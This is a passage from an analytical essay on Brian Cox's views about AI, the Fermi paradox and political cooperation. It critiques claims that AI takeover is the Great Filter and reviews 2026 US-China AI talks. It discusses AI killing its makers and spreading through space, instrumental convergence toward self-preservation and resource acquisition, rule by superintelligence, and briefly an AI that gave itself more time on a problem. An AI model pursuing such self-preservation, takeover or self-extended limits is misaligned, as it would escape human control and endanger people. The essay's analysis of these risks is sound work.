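or one to two civilisations in the galaxy at a time. Garrett says this is consistent with the failure of radio searches, and it is. But many other values of L would be consistent with it too. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years there would be 100 of them, and the nearest would typically be several thousand light years away, where present searches could easily miss it. Garrett also acknowledges that biologists suggest values for the living terms that are many orders of magnitude below his. With those values the galaxy is nearly empty whether or not AI is dangerous.

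The figure of 100 to 200 years is therefore an assumption about how soon AI destroys a civilization, and the lack of detected alien signals does little to confirm it. Garrett uses the figure to argue for rapid international regulation of AI, while admitting that regulation may be very difficult or even impossible. The strength of the case for regulation does not depend on the search for alien signals.

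### The machines left behind

An AI that killed its makers would survive them, whereas nuclear war might leave a dead planet. If the AI can run power stations and factories without them, it may also be able to build spacecraft, and Cox's von Neumann probe is itself a kind of AI. A takeover would then change who runs the technological civilisation without ending it. The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* makes this objection to treating "unfriendly" AI as the filter, and credits Katja Grace with a much fuller treatment.

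Garrett's estimate, N ≈ 0.01 L, means that one new civilisation appears every century. If that rate has held for the last five billion years, there have been 50 million of them. For AI to explain the absence of visible machines, it has to have ended practically all of these civilisations and then failed to spread from any of them. In his article for The Conversation, Garrett describes the filter as something that stops "most life" from becoming space-faring, but that isn't nearly enough, because even if 99 per cent fail, half a million are left. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point in *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, arguing that with a million very different alien civilisations, it would take only one that spread and remade everything to its liking for us to have noticed.

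Garrett acknowledges that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy, and he takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence of a filter. He concludes that the disaster must end both the biological civilisation and its machines. Nuclear war would do that if it happened while AI still needed people, but an engineered virus would kill the people and leave the computers running. He gives no reason why a superintelligence that survived its makers should always die soon afterwards. AI risk therefore works best as a filter when AI is a weapon, which is closer to Cox's worry about nuclear weapons than to a loss of control of AI.

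Ivliev, replying to Garrett in 2026, argues that AI makes the Fermi paradox stronger. Once a civilisation has machines that can mine, build and repair things in space without supervision, it can protect its knowledge with little effort by sending backups to other stars. He puts the filter before that point, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for humanity. AI could still be the cause, but only if it destroyed almost every civilisation before it could operate without one.

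AIs might prefer not to expand into space. Ivliev attributes a version of this idea to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that AI would make a civilisation's decisions more rational and so discourage expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that sending out a probe with an archive isn't empire-building. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that *no* AI would expand, but it doesn't settle whether we would see the ones that did. Ivliev expects successful expansion to be quiet, with small probes and little waste heat, and says that searches for alien objects in the solar system remain underdeveloped. If he is right, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence against surviving AIs than the objection implies.

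In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) offers a different reason for the missing machines. He thinks civilisations die out because they have too few children, and projects that about 10,000 people will be left around the year 3000 if world fertility settles at 1.35 births per woman. He suggests that machines will take over much of the work but remain tools, and stop when their users are gone. He also infers from the silence that machines never become conscious. That doesn't follow, because a probe needs only instructions to copy itself. Bacteria copy themselves, and nobody supposes they are conscious. In the full Big Think interview, Cox guesses that a computer could be conscious, though he says he doesn't know.

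Hanson answers that expanding civilisations may exist, but that by the time we noticed one it would be nearly too late. Aaronson finds this plausible. Suppose machines set out from a billion light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The light from their departure reaches us after a billion years, and the machines arrive only about ten million years later. This could explain why we see no such civilisations in distant galaxies. It explains less well why we see none in the Milky Way, which the machines could cross in about 100,000 years, so any that started long ago would already be here.

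*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox*, another forum post, imagines AIs that kill everything in the universe, so that only the first species ever sees an empty sky. Its author concedes that this may require travel faster than light, since otherwise other species would have time to appear before the machines reached them. Slower machines would be fast enough within one galaxy, but then the Milky Way would be silent because humanity came first, not because AI had destroyed earlier civilizations. We would still need to explain why nobody else appeared in ten billion years, and Cox's early filter would explain that.

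None of this means that AI is safe. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives an example in which a planet has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The rarity of intelligent life would fully explain why we have detected no other civilizations, but humanity would still probably die out.

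## 2024 to 2026: Cox on machines smarter than people and on political decisions

Cox discussed AI again in October 2024, during a three-hour conversation with the American podcaster Joe Rogan in The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2217* (2024). Rogan did most of the speculating, and Cox often replied with counterarguments that "you could" make, which he did not necessarily believe. Speak AI's *#2217*, an automatic transcript, labels the speakers but contains many misheard words, so it is more reliable for the arguments than for the exact wording.

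### Machines smarter than people

Cox told Rogan that humanity is on the verge of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He thought everyone agreed about this, though some might expect it in two years and others in fifty. Those estimates differ widely, but his argument only required AGI to be less than 10,000 years away, which is under a millionth of the galaxy's age.

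Cox finds it hard to believe that a civilisation with such machines won't send them to the planets and eventually to the stars, provided it survives long enough. Nobody seems to have done so. His guess, "in the absence of other evidence", was again that this is because complex life is rare.

This is much the same as the argument from von Neumann probes in his lecture, and it doesn't show whether civilisations are rare or die before they launch anything. Cox chose rarity because of the history of life on Earth, and nothing he said about AI supports that choice.

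Rogan wondered whether the universe naturally produces intelligent animals that build AI, which in turn helps to create the universe. Cox replied that an evolutionary biologist would see no drive towards complexity, because single cells were already well suited to their environment. Matthew Cobb had once told him much the same. If this is right, evolution does not tend towards AI, and most planets with life may never come close to having it.

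### Would the machines explore?

Rogan also thought a superintelligence might have no reason to go anywhere. He said people explore and compete because they are mortal animals with instincts about mates, territory and resources. A machine without those instincts might be content in a kind of Buddhist calm. If so, the galaxy could contain many AIs and still look empty.

Cox answered that brains are "just computers ultimately" and that he saw no fundamental difference between silicon-based and human intelligence. He accepted that human intelligence also depends on having a body, but pointed out that a machine would have sensors and access to its environment. It wasn't obvious to him that a machine would have different motives from ours. He said one could argue that curiosity and the desire to survive are "fundamental properties of intelligence and not of biology".

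The similarity between brains and computers doesn't establish this, since two equally intelligent systems can have quite different goals. But Rogan's conclusion doesn't follow either. A machine without curiosity or greed would still have reason to spread through space if more energy or material would help it achieve its goal. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. As evidence that machines would reject their programming, Rogan cited an AI that had given itself more time to solve a problem. That AI was still trying to solve the problem, so the example seems to be evidence against his claim.

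They then imagined beings that know almost everything. Cox thought "they would feel there was no point in existing at all". He said that hope and excitement, like a child's on Christmas Eve, depend on not knowing what comes next, and that the mysteries of the universe are part of what makes life worth living for him. Rogan objected that another kind of being might not share this human need. Cox called it a good argument and said he hadn't thought about the question before.

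Cox's view of all-knowing machines fits badly with his expectation that machines will explore. If the most advanced AIs see no point in existing, they may not bother to travel, which would support Rogan's explanation for the silence. But a civilisation could launch probes long before its machines knew everything. Even complete knowledge of physics wouldn't tell a machine what lives under the ice of a particular moon, so it would still have to go and look.

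### Rule by machines

Cox said that people might stop being the smartest things on the planet within a few years. He thought he "might be quite relieved", because he wasn't sure that machines could make as big a mess as people are making. In Speak AI's automatic transcript, he was recalling a conversation with someone who was "not worried" about AI becoming more intelligent than people. A second automatic transcript differs on who was not worried, so the phrase is poor evidence of Cox's own view.

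Rogan then imagined a superintelligent government that would immediately end poverty and get rid of nuclear weapons and dictators. Cox said he'd had the same thought: "how could it be worse?" He added that it could be significantly better.

It could also be much worse, as Cox implied in his lecture when he spoke about losing control of AI. He sounds more exasperated with human government than eager to replace it.

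Rogan himself raised the problem that people can tamper with an AI. He gave the example of a Google image generator that had drawn a racially diverse group of Nazi soldiers. He said that if a governing AI were not objective, whoever controlled it would have a superpower. Cox agreed, and said that defining what is best is a moral decision that people make.

This removes much of the appeal of machine rule. A very intelligent machine might predict more accurately than any economist how much a carbon tax would reduce emissions and how many households it would make poorer, but it could not determine by calculation alone how much poverty a given reduction is worth. Rogan replied that some priorities are obvious, such as spending money on raising living standards instead of on war. Perhaps, but someone still has to decide who pays and who disarms first. A machine with the wrong definition of "best"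 would also be very effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call the task of preventing this "alignment", which means making an AI's goals match what people want.

Elsewhere Cox has been more cautious. FFMS, a Portuguese foundation, describes an interview in which he says the chance of a conscious AI is remote, but warns of very serious risks if AI makes decisions for human beings. An AI doesn't have to be conscious to do harm, for example by refusing someone medical treatment. In the Guardian's *Brian Cox* (April 2026), he said that nobody knows how powerful AI will become, and that this is both exciting and potentially a problem.

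### Oppenheimer and the purpose of democracy

If people have to make the moral decisions, they need a way to disagree without destroying each other. Cox's thinking about this owes something to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Cox told Rogan that the BBC had asked him to look at Oppenheimer's Reith Lectures, a 1953 series of radio talks. He said people considered the lectures a failure because nobody understood them.

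According to Cox, Oppenheimer felt that he had given humanity the means by which it would destroy itself, and that scientific know-how had exceeded wisdom and political skill. Cox called this "arguably true". He had said almost the same thing to the Sunday Times in 2016. He didn't tell Rogan when he had first read Oppenheimer, so the lectures may have given him the idea or only confirmed it.

Cox said that Oppenheimer couldn't see how humanity would avoid destroying itself. It has avoided this so far, which gives us a little evidence about the size of the danger. If the risk of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one in the 73 years since the lectures would have been about one in 2,200. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 48 per cent. The record is strong evidence against the most pessimistic estimates, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 per cent a year,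 which is still dangerous.

Oppenheimer also looked for a political lesson in quantum mechanics. An electron sometimes behaves like a particle and sometimes like a spread-out wave, and neither picture is adequate alone. Cox said a society is likewise both a collection of individuals with strong views and a whole that has to hold together. A person of substance needs an "anchor", convictions to argue for, but must recognise that other people have different anchors, some of which may be nonsense.

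The physics of electrons is only an analogy for tolerating opponents, and Cox's political argument doesn't depend on it. He had read somewhere that democracy is "a technology to avoid civil war", and he argued that its primary function is to ensure that the losing side has a chance to win later. If people can avoid war, they have time to sort out everything else.

This works within a country because the losers can wait for the next election. Countries have no equivalent arrangement with each other. The United States and China can't take turns governing the world's AI, so even two healthy democracies could end up in a dangerous race. Avoiding a late filter that operates through war or uncontrolled technology requires an international solution too.

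Cox also told Rogan that democracy requires an educated population, and that societies haven't yet adapted to the internet. He had made a similar case with Jeff Forshaw in Big Issue, shortly before Donald Trump first became president. Cox said civilisation depends on having enough people who understand evidence and think it good to change their minds when new evidence arrives. He called certainty "the road back to the caves" and had wanted to name their book "How to Think". According to the Irish Times, he also complained that under-investment in education has produced people who "don't know how to think".

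Cox was still arguing for public understanding in November 2026. In *Brian Cox says “everybody owns science”*, Frost (2026) reports from Starmus, a science and music festival in the Canary Islands. Cox told her that taxpayers pay for science and so "have a right to the knowledge we've generated". He cited the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said that nobody had democratised the learning in the Great Library of Alexandria. Sagan thought that sharing knowledge was the only defence against a possible collapse of civilisation.

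Better education would help voters judge claims about AI, but it is slow. Most children who started school in 2026 won't vote until about 2040, and Cox had told Rogan that machines might overtake people within a few years. Education also won't settle disagreements about values, as Cox's point about moral decisions implies.

### Technology ahead of politics

Cox returned to the gap between technology and politics with the futurist Brett King in The Futurists' *Black Holes and our Future* (2025). He said that humanity's technical and creative abilities are "running ahead of our political abilities". If politics can catch up, he expects people to be on Mars by 2100 and thinking about the first missions to Alpha Centauri. For now, societies are "pre-AGI" in how they organise themselves. He thought they were almost pre-internet, since they can't yet deal with the effects of social media.

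Breaking Banks, a sister podcast, published a transcript of the conversation without speaker labels. King seems to have brought up AI first, in a question about using robots to mine asteroids. AGI alignment first comes up during Cox's answer about global problems, between climate change and pandemics, but it may be an interjection by King. The accompanying summary includes alignment among Cox's points, but it isn't reliable about who said what. It quotes Cox as saying that the idea of limited resources is the worst civilisation has ever had, but in the transcript he attributes this to Robert Zubrin, an advocate of settling Mars. Cox did say later, after mentioning AI and quantum computing, that these powerful technologies "do not respect borders".

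Much of the interview was about research. Cox argued that governments and companies shouldn't fund only research they expect to be useful, because nobody is clever enough to know in advance what will be. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off radiation, which raised the question of whether they destroy information. Physicists working on that question now understand quantum information better, and some of what they learned is useful for building quantum computers. Cox said nobody could have predicted this when Hawking did his calculation, just as the early quantum physicists couldn't have predicted that their work would lead to the transistor.

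These examples are all successes, so a government can't use them to judge how much to spend or how often curiosity leads nowhere. They also add to Cox's other worry, because if nobody can predict which research will produce a powerful technology, legislators can't prepare for it, and more research may widen the gap he complains about. In Times Higher Education's *Brian Cox* (2024), he defended fundamental research across many disciplines, not only physics, and according to the headline he called humanities research "absolutely vital". History, law and political science might help institutions catch up, though they would have to influence politicians as well as scholars.

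### Problems that force states to agree

Cox told King there was reason for optimism because some problems leave states no choice but to cooperate. A satellite may be above Britain for 15 or 20 minutes before it passes over another country, so no country can manage space traffic alone. Climate change and pandemics are also global. He thought the outcome would be "make or break", and that rules for space might prompt wider agreement.

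This is more hopeful than his 2016 suggestion, which explains a silent galaxy only if almost no civilisation learns to cooperate in time.

Cox has good examples of cooperation. He told King that the International Space Station is a model of it, and in Big Issue North's *Mr bright side* (2022) he said there is only one Large Hadron Collider because the world can only afford one. But the partners in both projects get something they could hardly build alone, while a country that leads in AI may think it has more to lose from an agreement.

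Suppose, for example, that two states each gain 3 if they use the same rules for satellites and nothing if they use different ones. Once they have agreed on the rules, neither has a reason to break away. Now suppose they are developing AI instead. If both hold back, each gains 3, and if both race, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

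The calculation changes if leaders believe the winner would lose control of its own AI. Racing alone is then no longer worth 4, and holding back becomes attractive if the other side also holds back. So a global danger forces states to agree only once they recognise it as a danger to themselves, and even then they need some way to check on each other.

Cox repeated to both Rogan and King Zubrin's argument that wars come from competition for scarce resources and that space has practically unlimited ones. He conceded to King that mining them is not yet economic. Even if mining becomes cheap and makes two rival governments richer, it won't end their rivalry over AI, because only one of them can be ahead.

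Cox told King that he could see no physical obstacle to a good future at the moment, only political and social ones, and that "maybe naively" he therefore thought people could overcome them. That inference is doubtful, because an arms agreement depends on what the other side will do, whereas people can calculate a comet's path without predicting anyone's choices. Cox acknowledged that a historian might tell him politics is more complicated than quantum mechanics.

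### The talks between the United States and China

In 2026 the two leading AI powers, the US and China, began to negotiate. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

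Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the most specific commitment. He said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether "involved" means choosing each target or approving a long list that a machine has drawn up. The announced measures also don't limit what either country may build.

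The talks support Cox's claim that politics is behind, but they don't show that it must stay behind. After the first atomic bombs in 1945, the US and the Soviet Union didn't set up a hotline until 1963 or sign their first treaty limiting nuclear arms until 1972. The US and China announced their incident channel less than four years after ChatGPT came out. That is quick by the standards of nuclear diplomacy, but it will only be enough if the two countries agree on real limits before they need them.
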